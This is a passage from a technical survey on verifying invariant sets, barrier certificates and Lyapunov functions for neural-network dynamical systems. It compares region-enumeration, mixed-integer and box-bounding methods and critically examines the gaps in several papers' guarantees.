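| MPC, four-dimensional plant | 4 | Barrier program (2024) | 192 | 17,689 | 2,886 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | Growth and attraction (2025) | 93 | 162 | 26 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Growth and attraction (2025) | 345 | 2,922 | 157 |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | Growth and attraction (2025) | 183 | 45,896 | 4,178 |

The two pendulums have different parameters and controllers, so their times cannot be used to compare the methods. In both four-dimensional examples, repeated splitting increased the number of cells more than 90-fold.

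Samanipour and Poonawala compare the sets in plots and report larger regions of attraction for the vehicle and the second pendulum than those from two earlier methods that train a neural network as the Lyapunov function. However, they certified a small ReLU network fitted to each closed loop and did not bound the approximation error, so the guarantee does not cover the original equations. In the MPC examples, the controllers were designed for a discrete-time model, but the analysis uses a continuous-time version.

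### Nonlinear plants with limited inputs

The 2026 paper adds a check against the original equations, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where the input u must satisfy A_u u ≤ c_u. The barrier function is still PWA, so its zero set consists of flat patches, on each of which h has a constant gradient s. On every patch, some allowed input must make dh/dt non-negative. By linear programming duality, a form of Farkas' lemma, this holds at x exactly when

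s·f(x) + λ·c_u ≥ 0 for every λ ≥ 0 with λA_u = s·g(x).

The input no longer appears, and the check minimises the left-hand side over x and λ on each patch. If the minimum is negative, no allowed input keeps the system in the set from the state where the minimum occurs. The algorithm then measures the difference between the true and modelled velocities at that state, adds a disturbance of this size to the affected cell only, and solves the linear program again.

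This verification has two gaps, although Samanipour and Poonawala describe it as exact. The functions f and g are nonlinear, so a general-purpose solver may stop at a local minimum and miss a violation. The check also treats each patch separately, but where two patches meet at an outward corner, a single input must keep the state behind both. For example, if u lies between −1 and 1, one patch may require u ≥ 0.5 and the other u ≤ −0.5. Each patch passes the check, but no input satisfies both conditions, so trajectories near the corner can be forced out.

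For the first pendulum, computing the barrier functions took 34 seconds and checking them took 12. For a cart with a pole and a force of at most 30 newtons, these steps took 1,349 and 117 seconds. The third example, checking whether trajectories from the square [0.5, 1]² avoid the unsafe square [−1, 0]², took 80 seconds in total. According to the printed equations, the derivative of each coordinate is its current value times x1 + x2 + 1, so every trajectory from the initial square moves outwards and leaves the domain [−2, 2]². No invariant set inside the domain can therefore contain the initial square, and this example can show at most that trajectories avoid the unsafe square until they leave the domain.

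### Checking a given ReLU barrier function exactly

A barrier function can also come from training a ReLU network, and then it needs a separate proof. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give a region-by-region condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Here the network h is the certificate, while the system dx/dt = f(x) may be nonlinear. On each linear region of the network, h(x) = w·x + b. If h is positive exactly in the interior of the set {h ≥ 0} and zero exactly on its boundary, the set is positive invariant if and only if

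w·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

in every region that contains a full-dimensional piece of the boundary. Regions that touch the boundary only at a corner or an edge need no check of their own, because the neighbouring pieces already include those points.

An earlier exact method from 2023 used a different description of the tangent cone and had to check every combination of regions that meet at a boundary point, up to 2^n − 1 combinations for n regions. The new condition requires checking each region once.

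To find the regions, the algorithm picks one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates the boundary. It then moves from region to region across the faces that the boundary crosses. This finds every relevant region if the boundary is connected. If the set has a hole, for example around an obstacle, the inner and outer boundaries each need their own starting point.

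Within a region, checking a linear system means solving a linear program. For a nonlinear system, Ren and colleagues first run a numerical optimiser, which refutes the certificate if it finds a point with w·f(x) < 0. Otherwise they use dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers, to try to prove that no such point exists. dReal allows for a small numerical error, so when it reports a possible violation, the certificate is neither proved nor refuted.

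This did not happen in their tests, which covered 24 networks for four systems. The new method verified 17 networks as barrier functions and refuted the other seven. The 2023 method verified five, all for the two-dimensional system, and gave no answer or ran out of memory on the rest. With one hidden layer of 32 neurons, the new method took 3.9 seconds in two dimensions, 5.3 in three and 88 in four. In six dimensions, it took five and a half hours with a layer of only 20 neurons.

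## Listing the linear regions of a ReLU network and computing its invariant sets

Ren and colleagues find only the linear regions of a ReLU network that intersect the boundary of a given set, but contraction and the transition graph require every region in the domain. Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) lists all the regions by moving from each region to its neighbours. Vincent and Schwager introduced the algorithm in 2021 and extended it to invariant sets in the 2025 journal version.

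### From one region to the next

RPM starts from any point in the domain and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the point and record its activation pattern.
2. Write down the linear inequality that each neuron's bit imposes. With N hidden neurons, these N inequalities define the region.
3. Remove duplicates, then test each remaining inequality a·x ≤ b with a linear program that maximises a·x subject to the others. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality is redundant. The inequalities that remain are the faces of the region.
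4. For each face, work out the activation pattern on the other side. If the pattern is new, add it to a list.
5. Take the next pattern from the list and return to step 2, until the list is empty.

In the running example on [0, 4], the walk starts at 1.6, where the first two of the four neurons are active. Their bits give x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 1, and the other two give x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 3. The linear programs discard x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 3, which leaves the region [1, 2]. Crossing the face at 2 switches the third neuron on and leads to [2, 3], and crossing the face at 1 leads to [0, 1]. The walk ends after four regions.

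Step 3 takes most of the running time and may need one linear program per neuron for every region. Vincent and Schwager first enclose each region in a box, which can let them identify up to 90% of the redundant inequalities without testing them individually.

Step 4 is harder in a deep network because switching one neuron changes the inputs to later layers. Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron's bit can change only if its input is zero along the whole face. The algorithm goes through these neurons layer by layer, recomputes each one's input on the far side of the face, and sets its bit to match the sign of that input.

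Some of these bits stay the same. Composing the example map with itself gives a network with eight hidden neurons, four for each copy. At x = 3, the fourth neuron of the first copy switches on. The third neuron of the second copy receives f(x) − 2, which is also zero at 3 but positive on both sides, so it stays on. An algorithm that flipped both bits would get the constraints x ≥ 3 and 3x − 7 ≤ 2, which only the point 3 satisfies.

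### Why the walk finds every region

If the domain is convex, RPM finds every region. Suppose it missed one. A straight segment connects a point in a region it found to a point inside the missed one. The places where several faces meet have at least two dimensions fewer than the space, so a small shift of the endpoint makes the segment avoid them. The segment then passes between regions through one shared face at a time, so the first missed region along it neighbours a region RPM found. RPM crosses every face of every region it finds, so it would have found this one too.

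Such a segment also limits how far apart two regions can be. If no hidden layer has more than m neurons, the first layer cuts the segment into at most m+1 pieces. The inputs to the second layer are affine on each piece, so that layer cuts each piece into at most m+1 smaller ones, and so on for later layers. With ℓ hidden layers, at most (m+1)^ℓ regions lie along the segment. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove a bound of this size on the number of faces between any two regions and note that it does not depend on the number of inputs.

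RPM needs to keep only the activation patterns in memory to continue the walk, so it can write each finished region to disk. If it stops early, the regions found so far are still available.

### How many regions a network has

The estimate of N^n regions, for N hidden neurons and n inputs, was too high for the three networks that Vincent and Schwager analysed as dynamical systems:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | N^n | Regions in the domain |
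|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 40 | 1,600 | 248 |
| Pendulum with motor | 3 | 32 | 32,768 | 217 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 2 | 1,100 | 1,210,000 | 244,920 |

For a single hidden layer with generic weights, the number of regions is known exactly. It is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N, k) for k from 0 to n. For deeper networks, Gaines and Bi counted the regions of small classifiers with 16 neurons per layer and averaged over several training runs:

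| Hidden layers | Regions, 4 inputs | Regions, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million |

A single layer of 64 neurons would have 679,121 regions with four inputs and 8.3 million with five, so dividing the same neurons among four layers gives somewhat fewer regions. Adding one input multiplies the count for the deepest networks by eight. Gaines and Bi stopped the search after eight million regions for a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained on Californian house prices.

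Composing a network with itself also adds regions. The network for t time steps has tN neurons, so the estimate N^n grows by a factor of t^n. For the oscillator, this factor is t^2, which is 25 for five steps, 100 for ten and 225 for fifteen. The measured growth roughly follows this pattern. RPM explores 7,362 regions for five steps, 33,946 for ten and 85,217 for fifteen, which are 30, 137 and 344 times the number for one step.

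The number of regions can grow much more slowly or quickly than this. The running example gains only three regions with each step, while the map that led to the Cantor set doubles its number of regions, reaching 2^t regions with only 2t neurons after t steps.

### Most regions have few neighbours

Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has at most 2n neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. They remove one neuron at a time, starting with the last layer, and count what disappears.

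Let r be the number of regions and s the number of faces between them. Each face belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2s/r, and the claim is that s ≤ nr. Now remove a neuron. Its input is zero on a surface made of r_h flat pieces, which meet along s_h edges of one dimension less. Let r′ and s′ be the numbers of regions and faces without the neuron. Restoring it has these effects:

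- Each flat piece cuts one region in two, so r = r′ + r_h.
- Each flat piece is also a new face, and each edge cuts an old face in two, so s = s′ + r_h + s_h.

By induction, s′ ≤ nr′. The surface has one dimension fewer than the space, so induction also gives s_h ≤ (n−1)r_h. Adding these up gives s ≤ nr′ + nr_h = nr.

The measured averages are close to the bound. With four layers of 16 neurons, they are 7.85 for four inputs and 9.80 for five, against limits of 8 and 10. Individual regions can have many more neighbours, and regions that contain training data often have more than 2n.

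The bound helps explain why removing redundant inequalities is important. If the taxiing network has generic weights, each of its regions starts with 1,100 inequalities, but on average at most four of them define faces shared with a neighbour.

The transition graph has no such bound. A rule that stretches distances strongly can spread one small region across the whole domain, giving that region an edge to every other.

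### From regions to transitions

RPM walks the adjacency graph, which doesn't show how the state moves, but the walk produces the polyhedra and affine rules needed to test for edges in a transition graph. The oscillator's 248 regions form 61,504 ordered pairs, few enough to solve a linear program for each. The taxiing network's regions form about 60 billion pairs. Bounding boxes would rule out most of these, and computing the boxes would take about two million linear programs.

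Running RPM on the network composed with itself also gives the edges. Each region of the composed network consists of the states in some R_i whose successors lie in some R_j, so it corresponds to one edge. In the running example, the seven regions of the composed network match the seven edges between R1, R2, R3 and R4. The edge from R4 to the outside node has no separate region, because the network applies R4's rule to all states above 3. Separating it requires adding the limits of the allowed set as inequalities.

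The regions of a composition of several steps correspond to the paths that trajectories follow over those steps, while the transition graph may also contain paths that no trajectory follows. Composing is therefore more precise, but it increases the number of regions.

For all three of their systems, Vincent and Schwager use predecessor sets and do not build a transition graph. They use expansion for the oscillator and the aircraft, and contraction for the pendulum.

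### An oscillator whose map is invertible

The first system is a van der Pol oscillator with time reversed,

dx1/dt = −x2, dx2/dt = x1 + x2(x1² − 1).

The origin attracts nearby states, and a closed trajectory around it repels them. The region of attraction is the nonconvex set inside this trajectory. A network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons learned to predict the state 0.1 seconds later. RPM listed the network's 248 regions in 2.45 seconds. It took less than two more seconds to find the stable fixed point and an invariant polytope around it to use as a seed.

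Vincent and Schwager then composed t copies of the network and computed the states that reach the seed after t steps. Exploring the whole domain wastes most of the effort, since only 2,525 of the 33,946 regions for ten steps contain such states. Their shortcut starts at the fixed point and continues only from regions that do contain some. It explores just 2,735 regions:

| Steps | Regions in the set | Explored with shortcut | Time (s) | Explored without | Time (s) |
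|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 594 | 5 | 7,362 | 98 |
| 10 | 2,525 | 2,735 | 42 | 33,946 | 627 |
| 15 | 6,569 | 6,898 | 157 | 85,217 | 2,280 |
| 30 | 32,753 | 33,500 | 1,956 | – | – |

The shortcut can miss states if the set being computed has separate pieces. For f(x) = relu(x−1) + relu(−x−1), the states that move into [1, 2] are in [−3, −2] and [2, 3]. A walk that starts in the right-hand interval stops at the region between −1 and 1, where f is zero, and never reaches the left-hand interval.

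This cannot happen if the map is a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous map with a continuous inverse, because the inverse then maps the connected seed to a connected set. Vincent and Schwager test for this with a 1975 theorem by Rheinboldt and Vandergraft. The map is a homeomorphism if, for each r from 1 to n, the determinants of the upper-left r×r blocks of all the A_i are non-zero and have the same sign. Once RPM has listed the regions, the test is very fast, taking 0.04 seconds for the oscillator.

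In one dimension, the condition is that all slopes have the same sign. The running example fails it because R3 has a negative slope. In higher dimensions, even an invertible map can fail the condition. For example, a quarter turn of the plane is invertible, but the upper-left entry of its matrix is zero.

Composing networks raises a separate problem for invariance. It gives only the state after t steps, so a trajectory could leave the domain in between and come back. For a homeomorphism, this cannot happen if the computed set does not touch the edge of the domain. The full set of states that reach the seed in t steps is connected, so it then lies entirely inside the domain, and it also contains all the intermediate states.

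Vincent and Schwager also ran contraction on the same network with MPT3, a widely used toolbox for PWA systems. Contraction had not found an invariant set after 200 steps and nine hours. The repelling curve probably has the same effect as the repelling point 3.5 in the running example, since states just outside the curve take arbitrarily long to leave. Expansion produced usable sets after a few seconds.

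### A pendulum with a weak motor

The second network predicts how a pendulum moves under a motor torque of at most 5 newton-metres. Gravity can exert a torque of up to 9.81 newton-metres, so the motor cannot hold the pendulum at every angle. The pendulum's speed must be at most 180 degrees per second, and it may not pass through its lowest position. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and takes the angle, speed and torque as inputs. RPM listed its 217 regions in three seconds.

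Here contraction did stop, after 61 steps and 5.4 hours in MPT3. The resulting largest control invariant set consists of 958 polyhedra in three separate pieces. In the middle piece, the motor can keep the pendulum from falling all the way down. In the other two, it can hold the pendulum on one side of the lowest position but cannot swing it back up.

Because the set is only control invariant, it does not certify any particular controller.

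### An aircraft that steers by camera

The third system is the taxiing aircraft. Vincent and Schwager combine its camera, controller and motion into one network. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line, up to 5 metres on either side, and its heading error, up to 15 degrees. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and each step covers one second. RPM took three hours to list the 244,920 regions, about 23 per second. Earlier analyses of PWA systems had dealt with around a thousand regions.

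Vincent and Schwager used the shortcut even though the map is not a homeomorphism, because exploring everything would have taken too long. They computed one-step predecessors eleven times, merging polyhedra after each step, rather than composing the network, to avoid very small polyhedra. The final set is a union of 28,715 polyhedra, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the stable fixed point.

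Vincent and Schwager warn that this set may not be invariant, because the shortcut may have missed some pieces. This is a valid concern for a composed network, but growing the set one step at a time avoids the problem. Every state in the new set moves into the previous set, so the new set is invariant if it contains the previous one. It does, because the previous set is invariant, which means its own states also move into it. Every region that meets the previous set therefore contains states that belong in the new set, and the walk reaches all these regions again. Apart from rounding errors, the taxiing set should therefore be invariant, although it may be smaller than the full eleven-step set.

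The guarantee applies only to the learned model, which computes one camera image for each state, but real images of the same state vary with light and weather.

The transition graph could be useful for this system, which has about as many regions as a 495-by-495 grid has cells. The regions are therefore small on average, and treating each as a whole would lose less precision than it would with a few large regions.

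### Listing regions in parallel

RPM checks each new pattern against a single list for the whole network, which makes it difficult to divide the work among processors. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this by working through the network one layer at a time. The first layer cuts the domain along hyperplanes. Within each piece, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of the network's input, so the second layer also cuts that piece along hyperplanes, and later layers do the same. Pieces with different parents never overlap, so different processors can subdivide them without a shared list. An earlier paper on the method, also titled *Hyperlyve* (2026), covered only networks with a single hidden layer.

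Within each parent piece, the algorithm crosses faces much as RPM does. After each crossing, it finds the largest ball that fits in the new region to check that the region has an interior. A convex-hull algorithm then computes the region's faces and corners together. When the network has few inputs and many neurons, this takes less time than solving one linear program per neuron.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every region, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, the program discards a region if the ball's radius is below a small tolerance, so it can miss very thin regions. The printed algorithm also defines each new region using only the faces of the old one. In the running example, crossing from [1, 2] at 2 would then give everything above 2 instead of [2, 3]. A correct program has to keep the inequalities of all neurons in the layer.

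They compared the program with RPM and with Relucent, the tool of Gaines and Bi, on a 64-core processor with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | RPM (s) | Relucent (s) | Hyperlyve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander controller | 8 | 2 of 64 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Lyapunov function, Lorenz system | 3 | 2 of 24 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
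| Stanford bunny (a 3D shape) | 3 | 3 of 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 6 of 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet (camera-based taxiing) | 2 | 7, up to 256 wide | 280,217 | over an hour | over an hour | 77.6 |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 2 of 256 | 6,370,164 | over an hour | over an hour | 940.2 |

The paper's main reported speed-up, more than 150 times, is over Relucent on ACAS Xu. On that network Hyperlyve is 44 times faster than RPM, but RPM is slightly faster on the lunar lander. Part of Hyperlyve's gain may come from using more cores, but listing more than six million regions in 16 minutes is still far beyond what RPM achieved in three hours with the taxiing aircraft.

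RPM's wrong result occurred on a network where many hyperplanes meet at the origin, and rounding error may have caused it. When an inequality touches a region only at one corner, the maximum of its left-hand side over that region exactly equals its limit. RPM would classify such an inequality as redundant in exact arithmetic, but a tiny rounding error can reverse this decision.

### Certifying a Lyapunov function on each region

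Yarbrough and colleagues apply their method to a different network from the ones that RPM analyses. The system dx/dt = f(x) can be smooth and nonlinear, and its controller can be a tanh network. The ReLU network is the Lyapunov function V, so the program lists the regions of V and not those of the dynamics. It then checks three conditions:

- V is zero at the origin.
- V is positive at every other corner of every region. Because V is affine on each region, it is then positive everywhere except at the origin.
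- V decreases along trajectories. On each region the gradient of V is a constant vector w, so it is enough to show that w·f(x) is negative there.

For the third condition, the program computes an affine upper bound on w·f(x) over a box around the region. If the bound is not negative, a linear program tightens it using the region's inequalities. If the bound is still not negative, the program halves the box and repeats the check on each half. Any violation becomes a new training point for V, and training and checking alternate until no violations remain. On one early candidate for the Lorenz system, the program found 221 violations in 12 seconds, each in a different region.

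The largest of the mechanical examples is a robot arm with two joints, four state variables and a neural controller. Its Lyapunov function has three layers of 14 neurons and 3,010 regions. Training and checking together took 53 minutes. Checking the final function took this method 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, two leading verifiers that treat the whole domain at once, had not finished after an hour. On the Lorenz system, Vibecheck was faster, taking 8.4 seconds compared with 11.7 for this method.

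The computation for an epidemic model with ten state variables took only 77 seconds, because the network for its Lyapunov function V has 24 neurons and 107 regions. The designer can choose a small network for V, but the number of regions in a learned model of the dynamics is fixed once training ends.

Yarbrough and colleagues state that the certificate covers the entire domain, but the three conditions do not prove that trajectories stay in it. One of their own examples is

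dx1/dt = −x1 + x1x2, dx2/dt = −x2,

on the square where both variables lie between −10 and 10. At the corner (10, 10) the velocity is (90, −10), so the trajectory leaves the square at once. What the conditions do prove is that the states with V(x) < c form an invariant set, if c is the smallest value of V on the edge of the domain. Since V is affine on each region, this smallest value occurs at a corner, and the program has already computed all the corners.

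The check also omits a box around the origin that extends 10^(−6) in each direction, because rounding errors make the third condition impossible to verify there. The set V(x) < c is still invariant if c is larger than every value of V in this box. Proving that trajectories converge to the origin itself requires a separate argument inside the box, such as one based on the linearised system.

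## Certifying neural networks without listing every region

A set S is invariant if no state in S has its successor outside S. We can check this by listing the network's linear regions, but a solver can also treat the activation pattern as an unknown and search for a state that leaves S. If it proves that there is none, S is invariant. We can also bound the network's output over small boxes of states, without using activation patterns.

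### One binary variable per neuron

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables may only take the values 0 and 1. To include a ReLU neuron y = max(0, z), suppose its input z always lies between −L and U, where L and U are positive. Let the binary variable δ be the neuron's bit in the activation pattern, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Uδ, y ≤ z + L(1 − δ).

The constraints reduce to y = z with z ≥ 0 when δ = 1, and to y = 0 with z ≤ 0 when δ = 0.

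The input z is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so writing these constraints for every neuron encodes the whole network. Applying interval arithmetic layer by layer gives suitable values of L and U. A neuron whose input cannot change sign on S needs no binary variable.

A PWA plant needs one binary variable γ_i for each of its regions P_i, and exactly one of them must equal 1. If P_i consists of the pairs (x, u) with H_i (x, u) ≤ K_i, the constraint is

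H_i (x, u) ≤ K_i + M(1 − γ_i),

where M is a large constant. For γ_i = 1 the pair must lie in P_i, and for γ_i = 0 the constraint has no effect. Similar constraints make the next state equal to A_i x + B_i u + p_i for the chosen region. On a face shared by two regions the solver may choose either one, so the check covers both rules if the plant is discontinuous there.

### Testing a polytope one face at a time

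Let S be the polytope of all x with Cx ≤ d. For each row C_j, a MILP maximises C_j f(x) over all x in S. S is invariant if and only if none of these maxima exceeds the matching entry d_j. If one does, the solver returns a state x in S for which f(x) violates that constraint.

In the running example, take S = [0, 3.5]. The first neuron is active throughout S, so only the other three need binary variables. Four of their eight possible patterns occur. To test the upper end, the solver first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program whose maximum, 4.14, is an upper bound on f. Because this exceeds 3.5, the solver then fixes the fourth neuron's binary variable. The bound falls to 3.14 if the variable is 0 and to 3.5 if it is 1, so no state in S moves above 3.5, and the other two variables don't have to be fixed. Testing the lower end also requires fixing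 one variable.

This procedure is called branch and bound. When the solver fixes only a few bits, one linear program can cover every region whose pattern matches them. In the worst case, however, the solver still has to go through all 2^N patterns of N neurons.

In the example on [0, 4], the MPI set is [0, 3.5], which contraction never reaches. The face test confirms this interval by solving a few linear programs, but someone has to propose it first.

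### A PWA plant with a neural controller

*Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2024) uses the face test to search for an invariant set. For a polytope F, let R(F) be the smallest polytope that contains all one-step successors of F and whose faces are parallel to those of the allowed set X. Computing R(F) takes one MILP per face. The algorithm starts with F = X and replaces F with R(F) ∩ X until R(F) ⊆ F. The final F is invariant.

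This algorithm removes states that lie outside an enclosure of the successors, whereas contraction removes the states that leave. On the running example with allowed states [2.2, 3.4], it produces [2.2, 3.2] and then stops at [2.2, 2.6], which is one of the three intervals that make up the MPI set. With allowed states [0, 4], it runs forever because the successors fill [0, 5], and intersecting this with [0, 4] gives [0, 4] again.

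Teichrib and Schulze Darup prove that the algorithm stops if applying R repeatedly to X eventually produces a set that lies in X and contains its own image under R. Whether this happens can depend on the face directions. For example, if a linear map rotates the plane by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.8, all trajectories converge to the origin, but the smallest upright box around the image of an upright square is 1.13 times as wide as the square. No upright box of positive size is invariant under this map, but a regular octagon can be.

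Their case study has two state variables, one input and a plant with four regions, one for each quadrant. Both state variables must stay between −10 and 10, and the input between −1 and 1. The original controller is an MPC controller with a horizon of ten steps. They solved its optimisation problem for 1,000 random states and trained a maxout network with three hidden layers of three neurons on the results. The algorithm stopped after one iteration with the invariant set

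[−7.15, 8.76] × [−10, 8.37],

which covers about 73% of the allowed box.

The plant's matrices explain part of the reduction. When both state variables are negative, the second component of the next state is 0.491 x1 + 0.62 x2, whatever the controller does. From the corner (−10, −10), this component becomes −11.11. If x1 is at least −7.15, the component's lowest possible value is −9.71, which is allowed.

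Applying R to this set another 81 times gives the much smaller box [−0.25, 0.32] × [−0.33, 0.27]. Each set in the sequence is invariant, and every trajectory that starts in the large set is inside the small one after at most 81 steps. The stopping rule ensures that the small box fits inside the limit of the sequence scaled up by 0.1%.

The 81 steps take 324 MILPs, one for each of the box's four faces at each step, and the stopping rule adds more. One could instead encode all 81 steps in a single MILP per face. This would give the exact extent in each direction of the states reachable after 81 steps, but it would multiply the number of binary variables by 81, and the resulting polytope might not be invariant. Teichrib and Schulze Darup report no solve times.

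The small box is not enough to prove convergence to the origin. To guarantee convergence, the control scheme switches to a conventional local controller inside an ellipse that contains the box. The ellipse is invariant under the local controller, and the origin is then asymptotically stable for every starting state in the large set.

One of their simulated trajectories starts outside the large set and still satisfies all constraints, so the set is not maximal. They regard computing the MPI set as intractable even for small networks, because it requires listing all the linear regions. This is too pessimistic for their example. If each of the nine maxout neurons chooses between two affine functions, the network has at most 512 activation patterns, and current programs can list millions of regions. The mixed-integer approach is more valuable for networks with too many regions to list, but this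 case study does not test it on one.

The printed encoding also has a gap because it requires the largest affine function in each maxout neuron to exceed the others by a margin ε. If ε is positive, this excludes all states close to a boundary between linear regions, where the maximum may occur. In the running example, f reaches its maximum over [1, 3] at x = 2, where the third neuron switches on, so the solver would return 2.5 − ε/2 instead of 2.5. The constraints in their 2025 paper no longer contain this margin.

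### Disturbances and nonlinear plants

In the 2025 paper, Teichrib and Schulze Darup add a disturbance d to the next state, with a separate set D_i of possible disturbances for each plant region. The disturbance enters the MILP as a continuous variable, and the variable γ_i activates the inequalities that describe D_i. The solver searches for the worst combination of state and disturbance. A set that passes the face test is robust positive invariant. Including the disturbance requires no additional binary variables.

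This also makes it possible to certify a controller for a nonlinear plant. One approximates the plant by a PWA system and chooses each D_i to contain the approximation error on P_i. The model's possible next states then include the plant's true next state, so every robust positive invariant set of the model is also positive invariant for the plant.

For example, let x(k+1) = x², and approximate the square by straight lines between its values at −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 1. The lines lie above the curve by at most 0.04 in the two inner regions and 0.09 in the outer one, so the disturbance sets are [−0.04, 0] and [−0.09, 0].

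The interval [0, 0.4] is invariant for the true system but fails the test, because the model allows the state 0 to move to −0.04. The test does not use the fact that the approximation is exact at 0. The slightly larger interval [−0.04, 0.4] passes, and all trajectories that start there enter [−0.04, 0.016] within four steps. Using the bound of 0.09 in every region would widen this final interval to [−0.09, 0.036], so separate bounds for each region are worthwhile.

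The true system converges to 0, but the model cannot be used to prove this because it allows a non-zero disturbance at 0. Teichrib and Schulze Darup therefore study when the robust sets can be used to prove that the nonlinear system converges to a small invariant set around the equilibrium. As in the undisturbed case, proving convergence to the equilibrium itself would require a separate local argument.

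### Choosing inputs with a grid

The face test applies to a fixed controller. A control invariant set needs a suitable input for each of its states. A single MILP of this kind cannot check that, because it selects one state and one input together. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, by Li, Wei and colleagues, combines a grid over the state space with mixed-integer programming to compute such sets. Ye and colleagues note that this method requires the ReLU network to model the entire system, and that the MILPs make large networks difficult to handle.

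Their own method, from August 2026, replaces the MILPs with bounds over boxes of states. It starts with the whole allowed set and processes each box as follows:

1. Bound every component of the next state from below and above by affine functions of the input u that hold for all states in the box. For each u, these bounds define a box that encloses all the successors.
2. Look for an input that puts this enclosing box inside the current set. If there is one, keep the state box.
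3. Otherwise, cut the state box in half and try again with each half. Discard boxes that fail at the smallest permitted width.

The algorithm repeats this with the remaining boxes until the set stops changing. Each box left then has a single input that keeps all its states inside the union of the boxes, so the union is control invariant.

To bound the network, the method encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the neuron's possible inputs and combines these lines layer by layer. For a ReLU neuron with inputs between −L and U, the upper line is U(z + L)/(U + L), the same bound that relaxing δ in the MILP gives. Similar lines exist for tanh, so the activation function does not have to be PWA. The method bounds the conventional part of the plant model using a Taylor expansion with a bounded remainder.

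Although there are infinitely many inputs, Step 2 needs to test only finitely many. The sides of the enclosing box move affinely with the input u, so the result can change only when a side passes an edge coordinate of some box in the current set. Each such crossing defines a hyperplane in the input space, and these hyperplanes cut the space into finitely many pieces. Testing one input from each full-dimensional piece is enough.

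A second algorithm computes an outer approximation. It marks a box as outside the maximal control invariant set if every input takes every state in the box either out of X or into boxes already marked. Boxes that are neither certified nor marked are undetermined. If there are both certified and marked boxes, some boxes must remain undetermined, because a certified box and a marked box cannot share even a boundary point.

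Ye and colleagues tested the method on two systems with two state variables each. The first is a car that has to stay in its lane, modelled entirely by a ReLU network with hidden layers of eight and four neurons. The second is a point moving through a fixed turbulent flow, where the input can add a velocity of up to 0.5 in each coordinate. A tanh network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons represents the flow. The times cover only the inner approximation, on a desktop computer with a graphics processor:

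| System | Smallest boxes per side | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, steering up to 5° | 32 | 0.35 |
| Lane keeping, steering up to 5° | 1,024 | 3.81 |
| Lane keeping, steering up to 10° | 32 | 0.22 |
| Lane keeping, steering up to 10° | 1,024 | 0.86 |
| Turbulent flow | 1,024 | 79.5 |
| Turbulent flow | 2,048 | 245.1 |
| Turbulent flow | 4,096 | 2,056.3 |

A larger steering range makes the computation faster, probably because more boxes pass before they need splitting.

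In the flow example, halving the smallest width quadruples the number of possible boxes, but the last halving multiplied the time by more than eight. Smaller boxes also require testing more inputs. Over its full range, the input can shift the next position by 0.02 in each coordinate, about the width of 13 of the smallest boxes at the finest resolution. Each side of the enclosing box can pass about 13 edges, so a single state box may need up to about 730 candidate inputs, compared with about 200 at the previous resolution.

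The two approaches have different strengths:

| | Mixed-integer face test | Bounds over boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | PWA, such as ReLU and maxout | Also smooth ones, such as tanh |
| Exactness | Exact for a given polytope and a PWA model | Conservative, but improves as the boxes shrink |
| Certified set | A polytope with chosen face directions | A union of boxes, which may be nonconvex |
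| Worst-case cost | Exponential in the number of neurons | Exponential in the number of state variables |

The face test needs only 2n MILPs for a box in n dimensions, so it may suit systems with many state variables and a small network. The box method, by contrast, could need about 1.1 trillion boxes for four state variables at 1,024 boxes per side. The network with 768 neurons would make a MILP hard to solve even if its activation functions were ReLU.

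### Errors in the model

All these certificates apply only to the equations given to the program. In the lane-keeping example, those equations describe a neural network trained to imitate a standard model of a car. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 5.06 × 10⁻⁷, so its typical error was about 0.0007, or half the width of the smallest box. An invariance proof for the car model would need a bound on the largest error, which an average does not provide. The certified set is therefore control invariant for the network but not necessarily for the car model, let alone a real car. Ye and colleagues leave robust invariance under uncertainty to future work.

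If a bound on the error is available, the box method can use it by widening the enclosing box by that amount on every side. For the car model, one can compute a bound because its equations are known. For a physical plant, there may only be measurements. Suppose that every state and input of interest lies within a distance r of some measurement, and that the network's error at the measured points is at most e. If the plant and the network stretch distances by factors of at most L_p and L_n, the error everywhere is at most

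e + (L_p + L_n) r.

This bound can be much larger than the typical error. The lane-keeping network had 200,000 training samples for two state variables and one input. In an even grid, these samples would be about 0.026 apart in each state variable, so r would be at least 0.013. If both stretching factors are close to one, the second term alone is 0.026, about 18 times the width of the smallest box. The factor L_p is also an assumption about the plant that cannot be proved from measurements alone.

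### Solver tolerances and rounding

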